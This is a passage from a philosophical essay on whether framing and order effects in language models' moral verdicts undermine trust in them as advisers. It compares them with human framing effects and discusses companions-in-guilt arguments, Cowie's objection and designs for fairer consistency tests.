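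Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, tried to remove the models' style. They collected yes–no verdicts and short justifications from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5 on 60 scenarios. They asked 230 other people whether they agreed with each verdict and justification, and whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. In dilemmas like Footbridge, where someone has to harm another person directly, participants agreed more with the newer version of GPT-3.5 than with people. When Garcia and colleagues shortened the older version's answers and added typos, participants agreed about equally with the model and with people.

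They suggest that writing quality probably affects how acceptable people find a moral judgment. But participants' preference for the older version was not statistically significant even before the rewriting. The rewriting also cut each justification to at most 120 characters and avoided abstract concepts, so it may have removed good reasons along with good style. In the original answers, neither length nor typos predicted whether participants agreed.

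Participants may also have agreed with the newer model because of its verdicts. It was less likely than people to approve of directly harming someone, and most people reject such actions. Garcia and colleagues counted agreement with the verdict as well as the justification, so participants could have favored the model without finding its reasons any better.

### Knowing or guessing the source

Participants in the same study agreed less with answers they believed came from AI, regardless of who had written them. They identified the author correctly 64% of the time for the older model and its human counterparts, and 71% for the newer model. But their beliefs may not have caused the disagreement. They may have guessed that AI wrote an answer because they disliked it.

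Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by randomly assigning 642 people to three groups. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27% of the time. The other two groups read GPT-4's advice and Appiah's and chose the more useful. The group that saw labels showing who wrote each piece picked GPT-4's 47% of the time, and the group that saw no labels picked it 54% of the time.

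Reading the advice seems to have made people much more willing to take it from an AI, but the researchers had also changed the question from whose advice people would prefer to which advice is more useful. They acknowledge that this may account for part of the increase. Only the labels differed between the other two groups, so the labels determined at least 7% of choices. An author's expertise can be a reason to trust them, so this may not be a framing effect, but the ratings do partly reflect what people think of AI.

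Hiding the source does not fully solve this either. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* reports that most of the students and experts in the original comparison worked out during the task that AI had written some of the advice, though participants said they could not tell which.

### Persuasion without better reasons

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) studied how people rate moral advice and whether it changes what they think. In the first of three experiments, they gave 189 people in the UK six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone agrees to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds that they could get $300 online. GPT-4o wrote advice for both sides, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD.

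On a 100-point scale, people who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read the altruistic advice. Participants considered the philosopher more reliable than ChatGPT, but there was no sign that this made the philosopher's advice more persuasive.

In the second experiment, 490 people first consulted a chatbot that gave either useful or absurd answers. One participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share and was told to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated the absurd chatbot far lower, but the researchers found no evidence that its later moral advice changed people's judgments any less.

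The third experiment varied the reasons. A chatbot recommended the selfish option to 663 people and gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated. Without reasons, the recommendation made judgments about 7 points more selfish. Judging from the figures, the shift was about 10 points with good reasons, but the difference between these two shifts could be due to chance. With absurd reasons, judgments became 7 points less selfish.

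Landes and colleagues conclude that people tend to defer to advice unless something is obviously wrong with it. Participants rated the advice with good reasons highest, so they could tell it was better supported, but the reasons did little to change their minds.

### From approval to reliability

People's approval is evidence that a model's moral advice is reliable only if they can recognize good advice. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that they can, and told Scientific American that it is "wrongheaded" to assume that casual ratings from online workers are more reliable than Appiah's judgment. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) points out that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to math questions would reproduce common mistakes, such as believing that division always makes numbers smaller. Similarly, people may prefer advice that shares their moral mistakes to advice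 that corrects them.

Ratings also depend on whether people like the conclusion. In the laptop experiment, participants gave the altruistic advice an average of 79 out of 100 and the selfish advice 39, although the same model wrote both at the same length. The preference is reassuring if the altruistic answers were right, but it means the ratings partly measure what participants already believed. Asking experts would not remove the problem, since framing affects professional philosophers too.

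If the wording of a dilemma influences both the adviser and the rater, high approval can even reward inconsistency. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, most people chose the certain option when the text described lives saved and the gamble when it described deaths. Suppose that people approve of advice whenever it matches their own choice:

| Adviser | Approval when the text describes lives saved | Approval when it describes deaths | Average |
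|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends whichever option the wording favors | 72% | 78% | 75% |
| Always recommends the certain option | 72% | 22% | 47% |
| Always recommends the gamble | 28% | 78% | 53% |

The adviser who follows the wording is by far the most popular, but reverses their advice every time the wording changes. If one option is right under both wordings, this adviser is wrong half the time, while one of the two consistent advisers is always right. Real raters also consider the reasons, so the gap in popularity would probably be smaller in practice. A study that used only one wording of each dilemma could not detect the inconsistency.

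The comparison with Appiah is also limited because one columnist does not represent all experts. The original study covers 20 of his replies, and *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* warns against generalizing beyond them, noting that writing a newspaper column is different from advising someone in real life. The paper also acknowledges that the researchers recruited their expert raters mainly through personal networks. A rater may prefer GPT-4's reply to Appiah's even when both recommend the same thing, so to learn which is more reliable, researchers would have to focus on cases where their verdicts differ.

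People reacted against absurd reasons, so they do notice some kinds of bad advice. If GPT-4 had often given glaringly bad advice, its ratings would probably have been lower, especially among the academics and clergy. The ratings are therefore evidence that GPT-4 is not a very bad adviser, but they do not show how often it would change its verdict if someone described the same problem differently.

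### A fairer test

Researchers could measure this by giving a model and a group of experts several equivalent versions of each dilemma. One version might ask whether to tell a friend the truth, and another whether to keep it from them. The model could answer each version in a new conversation. The experts would have to answer weeks apart, with other dilemmas in between, so that they would be less likely to remember their earlier answers.

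Both advisers would also need to answer some identical versions twice, so that researchers could separate the effect of wording from ordinary inconsistency. Aharoni and colleagues recommend something similar for models, with several versions of each prompt and several answers to each. A few versions should also change a morally relevant fact, to catch an adviser who gives the same verdict whatever the facts are.

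Such a study would need about 200 independent pairs of answers from each side to have an 80% chance of telling a switching rate of 10% from one of 20%. A single expert answering 50 dilemmas would not provide enough, so the study would need several experts, who would also be more representative than one columnist.

An editor could then rewrite all the advice in a similar style and at a similar length, keeping every reason, before people rate it. Different raters should see different wordings of the same dilemma, to show how much the wording affects their ratings. The researchers could report each adviser's switching rate next to its approval rating. If people preferred the model even though its verdicts switched twice as often as the experts', their approval would be poor evidence that its advice was more reliable.

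## Would the sensitivity that debunks models also debunk people?

The companions-in-guilt reply starts from three claims that cannot all be true:

1. If a judge's switching rate on moral questions is above a certain limit, nobody should trust that judge's moral verdicts without independent confirmation.
2. People's switching rate on moral questions is above that limit.
3. People may trust many human moral verdicts without independent confirmation.

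A critic who rejects models because surface features sway their moral judgments assumes that too much of this sensitivity makes a judge untrustworthy. Experiments on wording and order give some support to the claim that people exceed that limit, yet hardly anyone wants to stop trusting people. The critic therefore has to abandon the limit, deny that people exceed it, or stop trusting people, and abandoning the limit would undermine the argument against models.

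No published defense of language models seems to use the reply in this form. This reconstruction draws on the metaethical debate about companions in guilt, the debate about whether framing effects discredit human intuitions, and the experiments on people and models.

### Three ways to respond

One response is to distrust people as well as models. Under Sinnott-Armstrong's argument, people could still rely on moral intuitions that they can confirm by inference, but it is hard to find anything to confirm them with. Kumar and May point out that Sinnott-Armstrong himself thinks everyday moral reasoning cannot start without intuitions. They add that any test of whether an intuition is reliable depends on a view about which moral answers are accurate, and it is unclear how anyone could form that view without intuitions.

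Schoenfield (2022), in *Deferring to Doubt*, discusses a more general form of this problem. Giving up a belief seems reasonable when someone learns that the thinking that produced it may be faulty. Schoenfield suggests that nobody can find a well-motivated principle that recommends this without also recommending doubt about everything. The problem is less serious for someone who doubts a model, since they can rely on their own judgment, than for someone who doubts all human moral judgment and has nothing comparable to rely on.

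Another response is to trust both people and models, and deny that a high switching rate defeats trust. At the extreme this is implausible, because if a judge's verdict reversed every time the wording did, we could infer the wording from it but learn nothing about the case. It is more reasonable to raise the acceptable switching rate until people and models are both below it. But that would remove only one objection to models, and it would equally excuse any other adviser with the same switching rate.

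The remaining response is to find a relevant difference between people and models. Lillehammer illustrates the difficulty of such comparisons with an imaginary bird that has gills. Pointing out that fish have gills would not persuade anyone that the bird exists, because gills are useful in water and the bird lives in the air. Similarly, surface sensitivity might be tolerable in people because they have some other trait, such as an ability to correct their mistakes, but a serious defect in a model that lacks that trait. The difference has to affect whether anyone has reason to rely on the verdict, so pointing out that one of the judges is a machine is not enough.

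### A limit of 10%

The simplest difference would be one of size. Models might exceed a reasonable limit while people stay below it. Suppose the limit is 10%. Whether each judge passes depends on which changes of presentation the critic counts:

| Judge | What changes | Switching rate | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Surface edits to a Reddit post | 7.5% | Yes |
| Models | The post's point of view | 24.3% | No |
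| People | Lives saved or lives lost, corrected for publication bias | At least 9% | Possibly |
| People | Reading Footbridge before Switch | At least 16% | No |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because the models' rates include some ordinary inconsistency, while the human rates are the lowest that the group percentages allow. The 9% also assumes that opinion is about evenly divided.

Models pass if the critic counts surface edits but fail if the critic counts changes in point of view. People fail on the order of cases but may pass on whether outcomes are described as lives saved or lives lost. A critic who chose the frames after seeing the results could therefore favor either models or people.

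Mixing the frames does not solve the problem, because the result then depends on the mixture. Let w be the share of a model's test that changes the point of view, with surface edits making up the rest. The switching rate, in percent, is

24.3w + 7.5(1 − w) = 7.5 + 16.8w,

which exceeds 10 once w is above about 0.15. For people, let w be the share of the test that changes the order of the cases, with descriptions of lives saved or lost making up the rest. The lowest possible rate is 9 + 7w, which exceeds 10 once w is above about 0.14. Either judge would fail a test in which more than about one question in seven used the stronger frame.

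The critic also has to decide what counts as a switch. Across all the rewritten Reddit posts, 12.4% of the models' verdicts changed, which is over the limit, but the share of judgments that reversed whether the narrator was to blame was only about 7%, which is under it.

Whether a judge passes also depends on how many frames the test uses. If each frame has an independent 5% chance of determining a verdict, the chance that at least one does is 9.75% with two frames, so the judge passes, and 14.3% with three, so the judge fails.

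A fair test would weight each frame by how often it occurs when someone relies on the verdict. People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel usually tell the story in the first person, so the effect of telling it in the third person matters less to them than the effect of leaving out a detail. Researchers would have to estimate these weights separately for people and models, because people ask friends and chatbots for advice in different ways.

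Some results are extreme enough that the choice of limit hardly matters. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 contradicted itself on at least 91% of the yes–no pairs that Huang could compare. Any limit that people met would exclude that model when it answers in that format. The size of a framing effect can therefore justify distrusting a particular model used in a particular way, but the evidence does not support the general claim that models exceed a limit people meet.

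### How the stakes change the limit

No experiment can show that 10% is the right limit. McDonald and colleagues argue that the tolerable rate depends on what is at stake, and a simple calculation shows how. Suppose that a wrong verdict does harm L, and that a check costing C would correct any error caused by the frame. If the switching rate is s, at least s/2 of the verdicts are wrong, under the assumptions used earlier to derive that bound. Checking every verdict is then worthwhile if

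(s/2)L > C, or s > 2C/L.

A limit of 10% is appropriate when a mistake is 20 times as bad as having to make a check. If a mistake is 200 times as bad, the limit falls to 1%. People and models would both exceed that limit on most of the frames researchers have tested.

McDonald and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose choice to describe a treatment by its survival rate or its mortality rate may change the patient's decision. The stakes are the same whether the patient consults a relative or a chatbot, so they are not by themselves a reason to prefer human judgment.

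Models are, however, easier to check than people. A user can reword a question and ask a model again within seconds, while a person asked twice will remember the first answer. By the formula, an easier check means a lower limit, so it can make sense to check a model more often than an equally sensitive person. This is a reason to use models carefully, but it does not imply that their verdicts are worse. The check is also weaker than the formula assumes, because a user who gets two conflicting answers learns that there is a problem but not which answer is right.

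### Effects of format and effects of description

A critic might accept that the rates are similar but object that the effects differ in kind. People respond to descriptions of what happens in the case, such as "saved" and "killed". Models also respond to the letter beside an option or its position on the page, which have nothing to do with the case. Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements*, a news summary of Oh and Demberg's study of self-driving cars, reports their view that models behave fundamentally differently from people and that researchers therefore should not treat them as having moral values like humans.

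This objection has some merit. A person who reacts to the word "killed" is at least reacting to a death, even though the other version contained the same death, whereas a model that answers "(B)" to nearly everything is not responding to the death in either version.

However, format effects can discredit a judge's moral views less than description effects do. Suppose a confusing ballot leads voters to mark the wrong candidate. The result misrepresents what they want, but it doesn't show that they judge politicians badly, and a better ballot would fix the problem. Huang's results suggest that something similar happens with yes–no questions. Most of the newer models' bias toward "no" came from the word and its position, while their ratings of the same dilemmas were fairly stable across equivalent versions. A description effect is harder to remove because it may have changed what the judge thinks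 about the case.

The distinction also does not separate people from models. Changing a story's point of view altered models' verdicts more than surface edits did, and point of view is part of the description. People ranked two killings differently depending on whether they chose between them or filled in a matching number of lives.

Format effects still matter to someone who needs advice, but that person can reduce the risk by asking an open question or by also asking the reverse question. A critic could reasonably reject one-word answers from such a model while accepting its answers in other formats.

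### Correction and outside confirmation

People might also deserve more trust because they can correct themselves and one another. In the experiments, though, individuals did not correct themselves very well. Professional philosophers showed order effects as large as other people's, and telling participants to reflect did not shrink the effects. People did better when they saw both versions of a case and could reconsider, but a model can also compare two versions if someone supplies them.

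Correction by other people is more promising. In *Should Moral Intuitionism Go Social?*, Backes, Eklund and Michaelson discuss Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's 2020 theory of why moral intuitions are trustworthy. The theory treats moral intuition as a social practice and compares it with the practice of relying on perception. Backes and colleagues raise several worries about it and about social defenses of intuition in general.

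Framing effects are a reason for caution about social correction, which works best when people come to a question in different ways. If two friends hear different descriptions of a dispute, their disagreement may lead them to notice that the wording influenced them. But if both read the same article, they may agree and become more confident for a bad reason.

A program could imitate part of this by rewriting a user's question in several ways, putting each version to the model in a new conversation, and withholding the verdict if the answers conflict. Few people could test themselves so thoroughly. But a person who discovers that the order of two cases misled them can remember the lesson, while a model that starts each conversation afresh can't unless its developers store the lesson or retrain the model. Training for consistency has had mixed results.

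People also get some feedback on their judgments. Someone who advises a friend to reveal a secret may see a marriage end and judge differently next time. Such feedback can correct mistaken expectations about who will suffer, though it cannot settle how much that suffering should count against honesty. Models often give advice without finding out what happened afterward. This difference probably matters for everyday advice, but much less for cases such as Switch, where people get no feedback either.

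Relying on this difference creates a further difficulty. If people deserve trust because friends, colleagues and experience have confirmed their judgments, they do not deserve it without that confirmation. The critic has then given up the claim that created the conflict, at least for the verdicts that depend on such support. The same policy would also allow people to trust a model's verdicts after enough confirmation. A long record of good advice could provide that confirmation for a person or a model, although a model's record becomes less useful when the developer replaces the model with a new version.

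### One adviser for millions of people

A popular model can mislead millions of people, far more than a mistaken friend can. Such shared errors are harder to correct and can do more harm in total, but the size of the audience does not make any single verdict less likely to be correct.

Suppose that five people on a committee each give the wrong answer 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If all five instead ask the same model, which is also wrong 10% of the time, and repeat its answer, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time, more than ten times as often.

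This comparison favors people too much when the errors come from framing. Voting cancels errors that differ between people, but everyone on a committee usually reads the same document, and voting strengthens an error that pushes most of them the same way. If five people drawn at random from one group in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem voted without discussion, a majority would choose the certain option 86% of the time if their group had read about lives saved, and 7% if it had read about deaths. The gap between the two framings is 50 percentage points for individuals and 79 for these committees.

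A model with many users receives many wordings of the same question, so its framing errors will not all be in the same direction. The errors most likely to affect all users are those that persist across wordings, such as a general preference for inaction. A test that measures only changes in verdict would miss them.

The number of users is therefore a good reason to set a stricter limit on the switching rate of a popular model than on that of a private individual. The same reasoning applies to a newspaper columnist or a government ethics committee. But if a switching rate is harmless in a person, the number of users does not show that the same rate makes a model's individual verdicts unreliable.

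### Models learn from people

Models learn from human writing and human ratings, so they are not independent of people. A critic might object that a copy cannot be a proper companion. A newspaper that repeats an eyewitness's story does not confirm it. Likewise, a model's agreement with most people about a moral question adds little evidence that they are right.

The companions-in-guilt reply, however, requires only that the critic apply the same standard to people and models. It does not use models to confirm human judgment. Two siblings who learned their morals from the same parents are not independent either, but it would still be unfair to dismiss only one of them for a fault they share to the same degree.

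Trusting people while distrusting models is coherent, because training may add errors that people do not make. Cheung and colleagues found evidence of this in Llama 3.1, where strong omission and yes–no biases appeared only in the version trained as a chatbot. Distrusting people across the board while trusting models is harder to defend, because a model that learned from mostly unreliable human judgments would probably reproduce many of their errors.

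The exception is errors that vary from person to person, which a model could cancel out by combining many people's judgments. It could then be more accurate than most of the people it learned from. But it would not cancel out a mistake that most people share, such as a common reaction to a particular wording.

### Cowie's objection to companions in guilt

Some philosophers object to companions-in-guilt arguments in general. In *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work*, Cowie (2014) criticizes those that, like Cuneo's, defend moral facts by comparing them with epistemic facts. Cowie accepts that epistemic facts exist and that they share the features of moral facts that trouble skeptics. But Cowie claims that any argument for the existence of epistemic facts will undermine the comparison.

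One popular argument is that denying epistemic facts is self-defeating, because it leaves no reason to believe the denial. Denying moral facts is not self-defeating in this way, since a person could still have reasons to believe that no moral facts exist. The argument therefore protects epistemic facts but not moral ones, so the two are no longer on a par. Cowie calls this the objection from disparity.

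A defender of morality could look for an argument that protects both. For example, it seems plainly false that nobody ever knows anything, and just as plainly false that there is nothing bad about torturing babies for fun. But if the second observation is enough to refute skepticism about morality, the defender can use it directly and doesn't need a companion. Cowie calls this the objection from redundancy.

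Cowie compares this with an argument about mathematics associated with the philosophers Quine and Putnam. They held that we should believe in the mathematical objects our best science cannot do without, even though it is strange to believe in things that have no causes or effects. Their argument does not make such objects less strange, and it does not support belief in mathematical objects that science does not need. Similarly, an argument that people cannot do without epistemic facts would leave moral facts as doubtful as before.

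Cowie did not discuss language models, but the objection has a clear counterpart for them. A defender of models has to explain why human moral judgment keeps its standing. The reason may be that nobody can do without it. As Kumar and May observe, every debunking argument needs a normative premise that some influence on a belief is morally irrelevant, and experiments cannot supply that premise. Someone who rejected all human moral judgment because of framing effects would no longer be entitled to assume that wording is morally irrelevant. Rejecting models' judgments does not create this problem, so human judgment would have a protection that models lack.

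Alternatively, the defender could offer evidence that people usually judge well despite framing effects. But the defender would then need the same kind of evidence about models, and if it existed, the defender could cite it without mentioning people.

The objection has less force here than in metaethics because the reply for models tries to refute only the claim that a certain switching rate always defeats trust. Human judgment can be a counterexample to that claim whatever the explanation for its standing. The critic could exempt any judge that people cannot do without. But although everyone needs some human moral judgments, nobody needs a particular stranger's opinion about Switch, so the exemption would not cover it. If that opinion deserves trust, it must be because the stranger tends to be right, and a model could have the same tendency.

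Cosker-Rowland makes a similar reply to Cowie in *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments* (2015), arguing that such arguments can succeed if moral and epistemic reasons are fundamentally the same relation. Whether they are the same relation is a difficult question in metaethics. It is easier to accept that reliability is the same property in people and models, since in both it is a tendency to produce correct judgments.

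Lillehammer gives a reason to think the comparison is not entirely redundant. If it is unclear whether a feature that is harmful in one setting is also harmful in another, comparing the two can help explain where the harm comes from. Comparing people and models is useful in this way because the critic then has to say what makes surface sensitivity worse in a model.

### When order might be evidence

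Horne and Livengood deny that sensitivity to order is always a fault. They distinguish genuine ordering effects from updating effects, in which someone judges a later case differently because of what they took from an earlier one. They argue that an updating effect is not, by itself, a reason to consider a judgment unreliable.

This could be a relevant difference in favor of people. In the usual trolley experiments, people may have learned something from the first case. When a researcher swaps two answer options in a new conversation, the model receives the same information in both versions before it answers, and it has no earlier case to learn from. Reasonable updating might therefore explain much of the evidence against people, but it could not explain most of the order effects in models.

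The difference is smaller than it appears. Updating cannot explain why people told only how many lives would be saved respond differently from people told only how many would be lost. And the possibility that people updated after a first case doesn't show that they learned anything true from it. To find out, researchers would need to know how that case influenced them.

A fair comparison would also test whether models update, by giving them several dilemmas in one conversation. If a model condemned Switch more often after seeing Footbridge, its defenders could use Horne and Livengood's argument, as defenders of people do.

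Sometimes the order of events is itself evidence. Horne and Livengood discuss a child who sees her mother laugh and then scowl. The child naturally draws a different conclusion than if the scowl had come first, because the order shows how her mother's mood changed. The order of two options on a page normally contains no such information about the case, so this example does not excuse a judge who favors whichever comes last.

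Horne and Livengood warn that a rule against order effects would also discredit perception and memory, and this warning is harder to avoid. A critic can respond by objecting only to high switching rates. But the limit must then be loose enough for people to trust their memories and strict enough to exclude models, and the critic needs to measure switching rates in both human memory and models to know whether such a limit exists.

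### Which judgments can framing discredit?

May thinks the question of whether to trust a judge is usually too broad. In *Defending Moral Judgment*, a chapter of his 2018 book *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, he uses the dilemma that he and Kumar also pose for debunkers. Framing effects are his example of an influence that is defective but too small to make a large class of moral beliefs unjustified.

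The test is whether a defective process is the main basis for the beliefs, and Kumar and May think framing is not the main basis for moral belief in general. People condemn someone who deliberately and successfully poisons an innocent co-worker, and Kumar and May know of no experiment in which wording or order reversed such a judgment. They suspect that framing strongly influences only the judgments people make without much confidence about difficult dilemmas.

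If this defense works for people, it also works for many of the judgments that models make. Surface edits left more than 90% of the verdicts on Reddit posts unchanged, so the edited details were not the main basis for most of those verdicts. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered yes–no questions without reasoning, the word "no" probably was the main basis for many of its answers. Whether the dilemma leaves a judgment open to debunking therefore depends on the basis for that judgment, not on whether a human made it.

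The test is too lenient for some purposes, because a frame can cause a dangerous number of errors without being the main basis for most verdicts. Kumar and May ask whether people should give up their beliefs, while a hospital has to decide whether to act on a verdict without checking it.

The test may also be incomplete. Demaree-Cotton argues in *Debunking Arguments in Moral Psychology* that the mechanism behind an irrelevant influence matters too. If so, critics of models would have to find out what happens inside the model when the wording changes. Models' explanations of their verdicts may not help much, since they seem to change with the presentation.

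The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau defends a narrower class of judgments. According to Demaree-Cotton, he answered Sinnott-Armstrong by insisting that no change of wording or context would shift his belief that it is wrong to deliberately torture, humiliate and rape a child. Sinnott-Armstrong replies in a set of lecture slides, *Framing Effects*, that people should apply the general error rate to each moral intuition until they have a special reason to exempt it.

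Their disagreement is about which group of judgments a particular belief belongs to. Someone who learns that 20% of moral judgments depend on the frame should not conclude that their condemnation of child torture has a 20% chance of depending on it. The figure comes mostly from dilemmas that divide people, and there is plenty of reason to put that condemnation in a different group. Sinnott-Armstrong's policy is more sensible for judgments about new and difficult cases, because people often cannot tell by introspection whether their opinion is stable.

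Even judgments that seem obvious need testing, because philosophers can overestimate how obvious a claim will seem to others. For example, Andow found disagreement over whether a bystander's death counts against killing him, though this may have come partly from misunderstanding.

Models also give some verdicts that hardly change. The largest model in Oh and Demberg's study nearly always spared everyone when it could, and in Libert and colleagues' report Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 refused to trade on inside information at every setting tested. If people's stable convictions are exempt from the sensitivity argument, models' equally stable verdicts should be too. The argument would then apply to difficult questions but not easy ones, for both people and models.

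### Why equal sensitivity does not settle the argument from origin

Stable verdicts are still open to the other kind of debunking argument, which concerns where a judgment comes from. Suppose a company trains a model using ratings from sales staff who all think it acceptable to mislead confused customers. The model might judge this acceptable in every wording and order. Its switching rate would be zero, but its verdict would deserve no more trust than a belief caused by the Napoleon pill.

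Human framing effects cannot support the companions-in-guilt reply to this objection. They show that people are also sensitive to presentation, but not that people's stable convictions come from an equally bad source. A new version of the reply would need the separate claim that the history of human moral judgment is no better connected to moral truth than the training of models is.

A defender of models could use Street's evolutionary argument to support such a claim. But if the argument succeeds against human values, it also casts doubt on the human writing and ratings that models learn from. If it fails, it may fail for a reason that doesn't apply to models.

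Kumar and May think it does fail, and their explanation is useful for assessing models. They describe a parent who punishes a child whenever the child makes them angry. If the parent usually gets angry about lying, cheating, stealing and violence, the punishments can teach the child something about right and wrong, even though a parent's anger seems to have nothing to do with moral truth. The connection to moral truth depends on what makes the parent angry. In their view, evolution could likewise have led people toward moral truth by giving them concerns about suffering, fairness and loyalty.

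The ratings developers use in training may work the same way. A model can learn something about morality from raters who reward honest and considerate answers, but it may learn to sound right or to please if they reward confidence or agreement with their own views. The experiments on advice suggest that both are possible, because people noticed absurd reasons but also rated advice more highly when they liked its conclusion.

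Critics and defenders can therefore argue about training more specifically than about evolution. Developers often know what the training data contained and what instructions the raters received. Researchers can also compare a model before and after each stage of training, but they cannot rerun human evolution to see which moral beliefs would change.

People can also compare a model's verdicts with their own moral judgments. *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments* (2020) describes the dispute over origin arguments as partly about whether people have any independent reason to trust their moral beliefs. It is hard to see where such a reason could come from when all of human morality is in question, but when only a model's verdicts are in question, human judgment can provide one, at least for people willing to trust that judgment.

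That comparison could reveal an error that training added, though not one that people and models share. It would be especially useful if researchers looked for verdicts that stayed the same under every wording but appeared only after a particular stage of training. Cheung and colleagues compared the versions of Llama 3.1 in this way for two biases. Doing the same for a model's most stable moral verdicts would directly test where those verdicts came from, which measuring their sensitivity cannot do.
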